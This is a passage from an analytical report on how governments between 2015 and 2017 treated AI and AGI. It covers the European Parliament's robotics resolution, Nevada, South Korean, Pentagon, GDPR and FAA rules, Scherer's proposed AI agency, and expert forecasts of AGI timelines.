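| What might follow | Loss of control, perhaps a threat to human survival | Removed |
| Long-term benefits | "virtually unbounded prosperity" | Removed |
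| Asimov's Laws | For designers, producers and operators, until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | For designers, producers and operators, including those of self-learning robots |
| Research on risk | Short-term checks on what research programmes produce | Research into possible long-term risks and opportunities |
| Human control | Absent from the opening principles | Essential "at all times" |

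Asimov's Laws, from a science fiction story by Isaac Asimov, require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. Delvaux had written that nobody could convert the laws into machine code, so they had to guide the people who make and run robots, unless robots ever became self-aware. Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni proposed removing this exception and mentioning autonomy and self-learning, which existing machines could have. The final wording is close to theirs.

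The adopted version of the sentence on surpassing human intelligence commits the Parliament to very little. The qualifiers "ultimately", "a possibility", "in the long-term" and "could" make it hard to prove wrong, and it mentions no consequence that would call for action. Members gave no written reasons for these amendments. They may have thought the danger unreal, or merely out of place in a text on civil liability.

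The other changes suggest that they wanted less speculation of any kind. The committee removed the promise of almost unlimited prosperity, as Delvaux and two other members had proposed. It accepted Dzhambazki's recital on the trend towards machines with the capacity "to think and make decisions independently", but replaced "think" with "be trained". Marias wanted to mention Hawking's objections to AI, which the Commons committee had quoted, but no recital in the adopted text names Hawking.

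In the numbered paragraphs, the European Parliament added a request that the Commission (the European Union's executive) and the member states stimulate research into long-term risks, and a statement that human control of intelligent machines is essential. These additions may matter more than the warning lost from the recitals, because a recital only gives reasons, while a request can lead to funding or a law. But they are quite general. The Parliament did not distinguish between a factory robot with an emergency stop, which easily satisfies the demand for control, and a machine that can outthink its operators, which might not. Dentons, a law firm, gave emergency kill switches as an example of the final human control that the accompanying code of conduct was meant to ensure.

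### The request to the Commission and its answer

According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, members passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive, a law that member states have to put into effect. The Parliament can't normally introduce such a law itself. Dentons explained that the Commission may draft one or refuse, but has to justify a refusal. The resolution therefore required the Commission to respond but did not regulate any company or laboratory. If the Commission had agreed to everything, the resulting law would have mainly covered liability for robots.

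The Parliament had also weakened one of its larger proposals. Delvaux's draft "calls for" the creation of a European agency for robotics and AI, while the adopted text only asks the Commission "to consider" designating one. The Luxembourg magazine Delano (2017) reported that sources in Brussels found the draft far-fetched and that the Commission did not seem very eager to create the agency or draft a law on robot liability.

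In public the Commission was more polite. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, recognised the Parliament's report as crucial, according to The Parliament Magazine. He also pointed to Sparc, a partnership between research institutions and industry that was already looking at ethics and law. On 16 May 2017 the Commission published a paper in response to the resolution. According to the National Law Review, the planned measures concerned product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. The National Law Review did not list AGI among the subjects.

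### A comparison of the three approaches

Cath and colleagues compared the White House report with the Commons report and the European draft. They examined how each addressed the development of a "good AI society" and the responsibilities of government, companies and researchers in bringing it about, and where its recommendations needed improvement. They found that all three dealt adequately with various ethical, social and economic issues but lacked a long-term strategy. They also warned that teaching ethics to engineers and the public, though useful, could let governments pass their own responsibility to companies and citizens.

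They thought the European draft differed from the other two by treating AI as a component of robots and leaving out AI without a body. It also omitted accountability and transparency from its guiding ethical principles. But they approved of its mix of binding law and voluntary codes, because this gave governments a part in setting long-term strategy.

They wrote in the summary of their comparison that all three reports came out in October 2016, but the European text they analysed was the draft of 31 May. They noted, but did not analyse, the modified version that the Parliament had since adopted. Some of their criticism no longer applies to it. Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg had proposed that the rules should cover "liability, transparency and accountability", and the adopted text uses those words. It also has a new paragraph on explaining decisions that people make with the help of AI.

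AGI was not one of the three topics, so the comparison does not directly test whether governments had addressed it. However, Cath and colleagues thought that the three bodies might have prepared their documents independently. If so, each separately decided that AGI deserved no more than a small part of a report on AI or robotics. They did not work entirely independently, since the Commons committee mentioned the White House workshops. But Delvaux's draft came out only a week after the first workshop, and more than four months before the other two reports.

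### How much these texts say about AGI

None of the British or European texts is devoted to general AI. The Commons report comes closest to meeting the claim's other conditions. A parliamentary committee issued it in its own name as a finished report, it uses the term "general" artificial intelligence, and it came out within the wide cut-off. But it is mainly about jobs, ethics, skills and research funding, and its summary contains no recommendation about general AI. It counts against the claim only if a paragraph in a broader report is specific enough. The White House report, published the same day, has a much fuller passage on the subject.

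The European texts are weaker counterexamples. Delvaux's warning about human survival is the most alarming statement about advanced AI in them, but it appears only in a draft, and the committee cut it before the Parliament voted. The committee's report of 27 January 2017 came four days before the wide cut-off and has only one sentence on the subject. The adopted resolution has more authority than the draft or the report, but it came sixteen days after the cut-off.

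Even the draft mentioned AI surpassing people only in passing, in one sentence. The committee removed most of that sentence, but the Parliament still asked for a register of robots, a law on liability and a code of conduct.

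## What counts as a regulation: binding rules on AI and whether any reached AGI

The European Parliament's resolution on robotics was not binding, but other authorities had already adopted rules that were. By the end of January 2017, Nevada had rules for self-driving cars, South Korea for robots, the Pentagon for weapons, the European Union for automated decisions and the American aviation authority for drones. None of these rules mentions AGI by name. Several would still have applied to an AGI doing a job they covered, and the South Korean act comes close to addressing the worry behind research on AGI risk.

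### Guidance that reads like a rule

Ignoring guidance breaks no law, even if a binding rule would require exactly the same conduct. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates cars for the US Department of Transportation, published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* in 2016. The document is guidance, but this is easy to miss because a regulator's "policy" sounds like law.

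Most of the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy was not binding. It asked manufacturers for a 15-point safety assessment covering subjects such as cybersecurity, crashworthiness and ethics. Brown (2016), in a summary for *National Journal*, noted that the assessment was voluntary at first, but that NHTSA intended eventually to require it at least four months before a company began tests on public roads. The policy also offered the states a model policy, which the Department of Transportation described as suggesting areas for them to consider. NHTSA's *Request for Comment on “Federal Automated Vehicles Policy”* (2016) calls the whole document a "starting point" for guidance that would change with experience.

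Binding law backed the policy. The National Science and Technology Council noted that federal safety standards bind carmakers and that NHTSA can recall vehicles that pose an unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could therefore skip the 15-point assessment in 2016 without breaking any rule, but it could still face a recall if it sold a dangerous car.

### Self-driving cars in Nevada

Nevada's law on autonomous vehicles began as a committee bill, *Revises certain provisions governing transportation* (Nevada Legislature, 2011), and passed on 17 June 2011. *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law* (Blackman, 2012) quotes the law's instructions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to set minimum safety standards, provide for testing and restrict the tests to specified areas. While the bill was in committee, a commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2011) welcomed it as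 a way to test and certify such vehicles.

In the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.020* (2011), the legislature also defined artificial intelligence as using computers and related equipment so that a machine can "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Read alone, this describes AGI better than it describes a car, because it doesn't limit the behaviour to any one task. It is also a poor definition because it includes a computer-controlled shop dummy that waves at customers but arguably excludes a program that plans routes in a way no person would.

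The breadth of the definition had little legal effect, because the legislature used it only to define an autonomous vehicle, meaning a motor vehicle that used AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a human operator's active intervention. The law would therefore have covered an AGI only if it controlled a car.

The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012), which took effect on 1 March 2012, sets out the detailed duties. To test a car, a company had to show that its vehicles had already driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode, in varied weather and on varied roads. It also had to put up $1 million for up to five cars, rising to $3 million for more than ten, and demonstrate its "artificial intelligence and technology" to the department for approval. During tests, two trained people had to sit in the car, one of them able to take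 over the steering, throttle and brakes. The car had to record its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before any collision, and the company had to report accidents within ten business days. The department could suspend a licence if it had reasonable cause to believe that the AI was unsafe on the road.

Nevada therefore required official approval of an AI system before its use, which is the kind of control that some writers on AGI risk wanted, but the department was concerned only with driving. It expressly excluded features such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, unless the car could also carry out all the mechanical operations of driving without a person's continuous monitoring. A review of an AGI would have covered how it handled rain and junctions, but not its ability to write software or persuade people. Officials had built the scheme on the state's ordinary licensing system,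 including a form on which applicants declared whether they were behind on court-ordered child support.

Nevada later dropped the definition. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Chapter 482A* (2024) instead relies on an engineering standard that grades driving automation by level. It also uses the standard's idea of an "operational design domain", meaning the road types, speeds and conditions a system is designed for. A system defined by the conditions it can handle is almost necessarily narrow, so the revised law is further from AGI than the original.

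### South Korea's intelligent robots

The South Korean legislature passed the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* on 28 March 2008, more than three years before Nevada acted. In an English translation that includes amendments up to January 2016, the act defines an intelligent robot as a "mechanical device" that perceives its surroundings for itself, discerns circumstances and moves voluntarily. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence, so a robot vacuum cleaner could qualify. It also requires a body that can move, which excludes a human-level program running on a server. A later Korean study of "robot" as a legal term, *법률용어로서의 “로봇(Robot)” 개념에 관한 일고찰*, quotes a version of the definition that adds the software needed to operate the device but still starts with a device.

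The act is mainly industrial policy. The government must draw up a plan for the robot industry every five years, survey the industry annually and help disabled, elderly and poor people benefit from robots. Other chapters deal with investment companies and "robotlands", designated areas with exhibition halls and similar facilities. Private companies have few duties. A robot business must supply information when the ministry asks, unless it has special grounds to refuse, and only an investment company set up under the act may call itself an "intelligent robot investment company".

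One provision has a different purpose. It allows the government to issue a charter on robot ethics for people who develop, make and use intelligent robots. The act defines this charter as a code of conduct to prevent harm, "such as destruction of social order", that may arise as the functions and intelligence of robots develop. A national statute therefore expressed concern about machines becoming more intelligent six years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published. Of the five rules, this provision has the best claim to address the concerns behind AGI.

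The claim is still weak. Robots could disrupt society before they reach human-level intelligence, since cheap robots that did one job well could put many people out of work. The legislature did not explain what kind of destruction it meant. The act says the government "may" issue a charter and requires it to promote one, but sets no limits on research and no penalty for building a dangerous robot.

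### Weapons that select their own targets

On 21 November 2012 Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, and adds that such weapons did not yet exist. Since a government had already regulated a technology before it was built, the fact that AGI did not exist in 2015 does not by itself explain why there was no rule on it.

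The directive binds the armed forces and the other parts of the Defense Department. It does not directly bind a private laboratory, which would encounter it only by designing weapons for the Pentagon. Its main requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The strictness of the procedure depends on what the weapon does:

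- A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that a person has selected, goes through the ordinary approval process. If it is on an uncrewed platform and loses contact, it must not choose new targets by itself.
- An autonomous weapon that people supervise may defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but may not select human beings as targets.
- An autonomous weapon may use some non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.
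- Any other autonomous weapon needs the approval of two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before use in the field.

The Deputy Secretary could waive most of the conditions for the last group in an urgent military need, though never the legal review.

The tests the directive requires resemble some AGI safety research. Engineers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex environments and retest the safety features after each software change. But the Pentagon worried about losing control to "unauthorized parties", such as an enemy who takes over a drone. A weapon that pursued its own aims would presumably count as a failure, and the directive has no separate provision for it.

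The directive also does not apply to autonomous systems for cyberspace operations or to unarmed uncrewed vehicles, the systems an AGI would most resemble. It would not have covered a human-level program that the Pentagon used to break into foreign networks, even though a fairly simple missile that chose its own targets would have needed approval from three senior officials. That makes sense for a rule about weapons, since a missile can kill people whether or not it is intelligent. The policy sections do not mention artificial intelligence, and the Department of Defense did not tie weapons with AI capabilities to its ethical principles for AI until a 2023 update.

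### Automated decisions and small drones

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example would be a bank letting software refuse a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

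The right applies to a simple scoring formula and would apply equally to an AGI, as long as no person took part in the decision. It does not apply if the AGI only advises an official. That is a serious gap if the AGI is more intelligent than the official, who may end up approving whatever it recommends. The word "solely" does not settle how much the official has to contribute. The article also does not apply when an AGI designs a virus or runs a factory, because neither is a decision about an individual.

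The GDPR's dates also make it unclear whether to count it. The Union adopted the regulation on 27 April 2016, inside the wide cut-off, but it did not yet bind organisations in January 2017. Clarip's *GDPR Article 22 (Full Text)* gives 25 May 2018 as the date from which they had to comply.

The American drone rule, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), took effect on 29 August 2016. It covers commercial and other non-recreational flights by aircraft weighing less than 55 pounds. The aircraft must stay within sight and normally below 400 feet. A certified remote pilot must fly it or directly supervise the person who does. To get the certificate, the pilot must be at least 16, show aeronautical knowledge and pass a security check.

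The agency came closest to regulating machine intelligence when it dealt with automation. It considered a separate class for very light drones that would have required operators to control the flight path by hand. Several commenters objected, and the agency agreed that banning autonomous flight would seriously limit the use of these drones, so it left the separate class to a later rule. Amazon objected to the limit of one aircraft per pilot, arguing that it wrongly assumed constant manual control. The agency kept the limit because none of the more than 4,500 comments supplied data showing that one person could safely operate several drones at once, but it allowed waivers.

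An AGI could not have been the remote pilot under this rule because it could not meet the age requirement or pass a security check. It could have been part of the equipment, with a person responsible for it. The agency was worried about divided attention, lost radio links and aircraft falling on people, and its rule concerns AI only in that some drones use it.

### Targeting AGI and merely covering it

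All five rules could apply to an AGI without being about AGI, just as a fire code applies to a data centre whatever software its computers run. Some of the rules are more closely related to AGI than a fire code is. A company would have had to obey Nevada's regulation if its AGI drove a car there, and Article 22 if its AGI decided on loans for Europeans after May 2018. In each case the duty depends on what the program is used for, so it would be the same for a much simpler program.

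A rule that specifically addresses AGI would apply to a machine because of its general ability. For example, it might require a licence to operate any machine that equals people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Such a rule could apply before the machine had any particular use or had harmed anyone. A law that merely covers AGI doesn't specifically address it; otherwise, nearly every law on property, contracts or injury would count.

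### A launch in 2015

Suppose that in June 2015 an American company finishes a program that can do any intellectual work a person can do. It runs the program in its own data centre in the United States, lets employees use it for a month, and then sells access to customers. It breaks no contract and steals no data. The table lists the main duties the company would have had.

| Area of law | Before the launch | While the system runs | After something goes wrong |
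|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability and negligence | No approval or notice, only the prospect of being sued | Reasonable care towards people whom the system might foreseeably harm | Compensation, mainly for injury and damage to property |
| Export control | Possibly a licence to share listed technology with foreign staff | Possibly a licence to send listed software or technology abroad | Penalties for unlicensed exports |
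| Privacy | Limits on some training data, such as credit files or information collected online from young children | The same limits, and a duty to keep promises made to users | Action by regulators, and notices to people whose data leaked |
| Rules for particular sectors | None for a general program in a data centre | Permission for regulated uses, such as driving or medical diagnosis | Accident reports, recalls or loss of a licence |

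The first column matters most for AGI, and it is nearly empty. The company did not need a licence to train the program or switch it on. It did not have to test the program for dangerous abilities or tell any public body that it existed. If the fears about an intelligence explosion were correct, a rule could have helped only in this period, because the danger would begin at launch or even during testing.

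Export controls were the most likely source of an earlier duty. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export even within the United States, so the company might have needed licences for some of its own engineers. This depended on a list of controlled items, which included strong encryption, very fast computers and "neural computers", machines whose hardware imitates networks of neurons. The list had no entry for software that could reason about any subject, so a company that used ordinary processors and kept its work in the country might not have needed a licence.

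In 2015 the United States had no general privacy statute for businesses, only separate laws for fields such as health care, credit reports and children's use of the internet. A program trained on books and public web pages would have raised few questions under these laws. European data protection law could have applied if the company had operations in Europe. The directive that the General Data Protection Regulation later replaced already contained a right concerning automated decisions, which would have protected a European loan applicant but would not have given anyone a say in whether the machine should run.

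Sector-specific rules would have applied once the company put its program to work. To test it as a driver on Nevada's roads, the company would have had to meet the mileage, bond and demonstration requirements. To fly commercial drones, it would have needed individual permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, because the general rule for small drones was still a year away. Directive 3000.09 would have been relevant only if the company built weapons for the Pentagon. A general system might have needed approval from many agencies, each examining a small part of what it could do.

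After an accident, an injured person could have sued. American courts had not settled whether software without a physical form was a "product", so a strict liability claim, which doesn't require proof of fault, might have failed. A negligence claim would have required the victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and could have foreseen that kind of harm. Foreseeability is harder to show when a machine finds a solution that nobody expected. Someone who lost only money would often have had no tort claim against the maker.

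The government could have used existing powers in response to an event such as a crime or a sale, but not simply because the company switched on the machine. Prosecutors could have acted if the company used its system to break into computers, and a court could have ordered it to stop a specific unlawful activity. If a foreign buyer had tried to acquire the company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could have reviewed the deal on national security grounds. President Trump later followed the committee's advice in September 2017 and blocked a Chinese firm from buying Lattice Semiconductor, whose chips are important for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019).

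### Why Scherer thought advance rules were hard to write

Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published in its final form in 2016, explains much of why no binding rule addressed AGI. Scherer began with the difficulty of defining AI. Most definitions refer to human intelligence, which is itself hard to define, and the tasks that people regard as signs of intelligence change once machines can do them. A regulator needs a stable definition to know whom a rule binds. Nevada avoided this difficulty by defining AI only in the context of autonomous cars.

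Even with a good definition, Scherer thought, four features of AI research would make it hard to supervise in advance:

- It can be *discreet*, because it needs little visible infrastructure, unlike a nuclear plant.
- It can be *diffuse*, with contributors in many places who may not belong to the same organisation.
- It can be *discrete*, because people can develop components separately and combine them later for a purpose that the original developers never considered.
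- It can be *opaque*, because outsiders, and sometimes the developers themselves, may be unable to tell how a system works or find its flaws.

Scherer also found it hard to rely on lawsuits after harm has occurred. A system that learns may act in ways its designers could not foresee, and a court may hesitate to hold them responsible. People may also lose control of the system. He distinguished a loss of local control, in which the person legally responsible can no longer control the system, from a loss of general control, in which nobody can. Compensation is a possible response to the first but does little about the second, because the harm may still be going on.

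How discreet AGI research would be depends on how much computing power it needs. A program that ran on a laptop would be almost impossible to find, but officials could track the large amounts of electricity and specialised equipment used by one that filled a data centre. Opacity is a worse problem for AGI than for narrow systems, because no inspector could list every situation in which AGI should be tested.

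Scherer proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which Congress would create an agency to define AI, set safety standards and certify systems. Certification would be voluntary, but the liability rules would encourage it. Victims harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while the designers, manufacturers and sellers of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and a victim could recover the whole loss from any of them. Scherer gave policy decisions to the agency because its staff could acquire technical knowledge that legislators lack, and left individual disputes to the courts because they are used to working out who caused an injury.

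The scheme would not require the agency to find every programmer, because a developer who stayed hidden would still risk ruinous damages if the system hurt someone. It also avoids banning useful products while officials decide.

Strict liability is a weak deterrent against very large harms because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a launch has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million, a thousandth of the expected harm. Liability offers no deterrent against human extinction, since no claimants or courts would remain. Scherer's act was therefore much better suited to faulty cars and medical software than to the catastrophe that Bostrom feared.

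Developers need to run a system before they can certify it, so Scherer proposed to exempt tests in secure environments from strict liability. The month of internal use in the 2015 example might well have qualified. The exemption is sensible for a narrow system, but Andrew Critch's objection that the test could be the dangerous step applies to an AGI. Requiring a licence before training or testing would close this gap, but it would bring back the problem of finding everyone who needs one.

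Others thought no new agency was necessary. According to the National Science and Technology Council, most of those who responded to the White House in 2016 said the goals and structure of existing regulation were sufficient and agencies should adapt it to AI. Car regulators, for example, would handle AI in cars. The council agreed that officials should first ask whether existing rules already covered a risk, and it recommended that agencies recruit senior technical experts. This approach suits cars and drones, which already have regulators, but it leaves out a general system that has not yet entered any regulated field. The agency Scherer proposed would at least have had the authority to consider such a system.

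### What naming AGI in law looks like

Legislators did name AGI in later texts. In December 2017, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, which defined AGI separately from narrow AI. Its definition built on the White House's 2016 description of "General AI", adding emotional and social behaviour to cognitive behaviour. The bill, which did not become law, would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI but would not have restricted AGI.

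As late as November 2019, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the American government had no official definition of AI of any kind. Congress had defined the term in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, but only for one section, and had told the Secretary of Defense to produce his own definition.

In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures whose title refers to promoting innovation in general AI. The Chinese term can mean either AGI in the strict sense or the large general-purpose models of the time, and the measures deal largely with computing power, data and uses for such models. They come closer to specifically addressing AGI than anything from the mid-2010s, but they are mainly a plan for city departments to help an industry. They do not prohibit companies from building AGI or require them to seek permission.

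The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies whose models count as "general-purpose AI models", meaning that they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It adds further duties for the most powerful ones. The act would almost certainly cover an AGI sold in Europe, but it is not specific to AGI, since it also covers models far below the human level.

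The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 comes closer to passing the test. It mentions AGI by name and orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI. Like Directive 3000.09, it binds the Pentagon but not private laboratories. The committee requirement is one provision in a very long act, so it meets only the loose reading of "specifically".

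In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that went further in substance. It would have required developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying them, and it defined artificial superintelligence as one of the programme's concerns. That requirement would have filled part of the empty column in the 2015 example, but a bill has no legal force unless it is enacted.

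By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence names the subject in its title but is voluntary, so a company could abandon it without breaking any law. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

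## Why early policy documents dealt with narrow AI

By the end of January 2017, governments and parliaments had published a good deal about AI, most of it on cars, drones, jobs and data. The Commons report had one paragraph on AGI, and the White House report had about two pages. There are five common explanations: experts thought AGI was distant; agencies had powers over products and sectors, but not over intelligence as such; AGI was hard to define in a legal text; narrow AI was already causing problems; and many researchers and companies thought talk of AGI was misleading. All five may be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about when governments would take up AGI, so later events can help to choose between them.

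### How distant experts thought AGI was

Officials said they focused on narrow AI because general AI was still far off. In their letter introducing the White House report, John Holdren and Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. They cited no source. Later in the report, the National Science and Technology Council cited a survey whose respondents thought general AI was considerably more likely to arrive early.

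In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported answers from 170 people in four groups, approached between November 2012 and May 2013. Beckstead and Ord had used only the answers from one group, the most-cited researchers. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions. They called it "high-level machine intelligence" because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would have linked the questionnaire to particular camps. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine or tick "never".

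| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Implied chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 31% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 41% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 31% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 28% |
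| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 41% |

The years are medians. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that the probability rises in a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates. For all respondents together, it rises 40 percentage points in the 18 years from 2022 to 2040. By 2036, 14 of those years have passed, so the figure is 10 + (14/18) × 40, or about 41%.

The median answer for 2036 has to lie between 10% and 50%, even if opinion did not follow a straight line. "Very unlikely" suggests a lower probability than that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses the phrase for probabilities of 10% or lower. Holdren and Smith may have meant it more loosely, but few people would call a 41% chance, or even a 28% chance, very unlikely.

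The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the two forecasts are about different machines. A system that could do 60% of professions as well as a typical worker would meet the survey's definition but could fall well short of human-level general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should have explained what they meant by "most" professions. The council blurred the difference by describing the survey as being about "human-level General AI". The survey also assumed that science would continue undisturbed, which makes its dates a little earlier than those of an unconditional forecast.

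The sample matters at least as much, because 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI. Müller and Bostrom describe this group as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. Its medians at 10% and 50% are the same as the whole sample's. In each of the other three groups, the implied chance by 2036 is about 30%. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never", which 4% of respondents did for the 50% question and 16.5% did for the 90% question.

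People who thought the subject confused may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. All three expected the machine earlier than the mean date for their group, but that is far too few answers to settle whether the majority who did not reply were more sceptical.

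Surveys of other groups gave later dates. Organisers of a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 answered that it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said "never". A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) largely repeated, used a much stricter standard, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its combined forecast was a 10% chance by about 2025 and a 50% chance by about 2061. Linear interpolation between those points gives roughly 22% by 2036. The survey's results came out after the White House letter.

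Holdren and Smith could therefore have defended "unlikely", but "very unlikely" was a more confident judgment than any of the survey's four groups gave. Only the 2006 answers clearly support it.

### The record of past predictions

Expert opinion may also have been a poor guide to whether human-level AI was near or distant. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The most common forecast, made in 34 of the 95 predictions, was that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the idea that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

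They also explained why it is hard to become skilled at forecasting AGI. Forecasters improve when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody had ever seen a human-level machine arrive. People are fairly good at predicting how long a large amount of known work will take, but much worse at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. If AGI needed new ideas, predicting when it would arrive was about as hard as predicting when a famous mathematical conjecture would be proved.

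Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and several people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In Armstrong's new breakdown, 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. AGI researchers were therefore more optimistic about AGI, as they were in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

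The National Science and Technology Council used a later paper from the same project, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), to warn that forecasting was difficult. The Council wrote that most of the 95 forecasts had put General AI "in the next 20 years". The 2012 analysis supports a weaker claim, that 16 to 25 years was the most common range, with only about a third of the predictions. The failure of past optimistic forecasts is a reason to distrust early dates, but it isn't evidence for any particular late date.

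A month before the White House report, a Stanford University panel found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind" (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*). The 17-member panel thought machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own were unlikely in the near future. It studied everyday life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and was not trying to forecast 2050. Officials who wanted to concentrate on practical matters could cite the report, but its finding that the threat was not imminent did not mean that it was decades away.

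Even a reliable forecast that general AI was several decades away would not fully explain why early policy documents neglected it. Governments plan for distant events when they think the stakes are high, as they do with nuclear waste and pensions. In 2012, the Pentagon wrote rules for autonomous weapons that nobody had built. The 2016 federal research plan treated the fact that general AI was far off as a reason to start work on it early.

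As of late 2026, forecasts still disagree about when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests, was 2047. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a machine better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version.

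### Agencies with powers over products

Most regulators supervise something in particular, such as cars, aircraft, medicines or banks. An official at a car regulator who read about AGI in 2015 would have had no one to regulate and no authority to act. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington and a member of the Stanford panel, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) that American federal agencies, states and cities each dealt in isolation with the parts of AI that most concerned them.

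Proposals for a body with wider responsibilities had failed for decades. Calo recalled that John F. Kennedy declined a request in 1960 for a conference on robots and labour, and that later calls for a Federal Automation Commission also failed. Calo searched for congressional hearings on AI and found none before 2016. On 30 November of that year, Senator Ted Cruz chaired what his office called the first hearing devoted solely to AI.

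Government also lacked people who understood the technology. Calo wrote that public bodies hire slowly and compete with industry for the same specialists. The National Science and Technology Council noted that research money was spread unevenly, with more than $30 billion a year for the National Institutes of Health and $14 million for the Department of Labor. An office with so little research money will probably study the technology that is about to affect its own work.

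The lack of an agency for general intelligence explains the lack of a binding rule well but the lack of a report poorly, since writing a report requires no regulatory powers. Britain's Government Office for Science and the White House science office could study any technology they liked, and parliamentary committees choose many of their own subjects. Congress can also create an agency when it wants one, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, a year after the first atomic bomb. The lack of an agency is therefore partly a result of low interest in AGI as well as a cause of it.

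### Nothing definite to regulate

A rule has to specify whom it applies to, and in 2016 even "AI" had no agreed definition. The council admitted this, and Scherer had already given it as a reason why it would be hard to write rules in advance.

The term AGI was no more clearly defined. Calo used it for systems that work in more than one domain "without necessarily mastering all cognitive tasks". A single program that played chess and translated French might meet his definition but would fall far short of the White House's, which required the full range of cognitive tasks. A licensing rule based on Calo's usage could have covered ordinary software within a few years, while one based on the White House definition might have applied only after the danger had arisen.

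But vagueness seldom stops legislators. American consumer law forbids "unfair and deceptive" practices, and Calo himself praised that standard for staying useful as technology changed. Nevada passed a law with a very poor definition of AI. Reports need even less precision, and the council dealt with the problem in one sentence. The difficulty of defining AGI probably made a narrow, enforceable rule less likely, but it doesn't explain why nobody wrote a general study.

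### Problems that had already arrived

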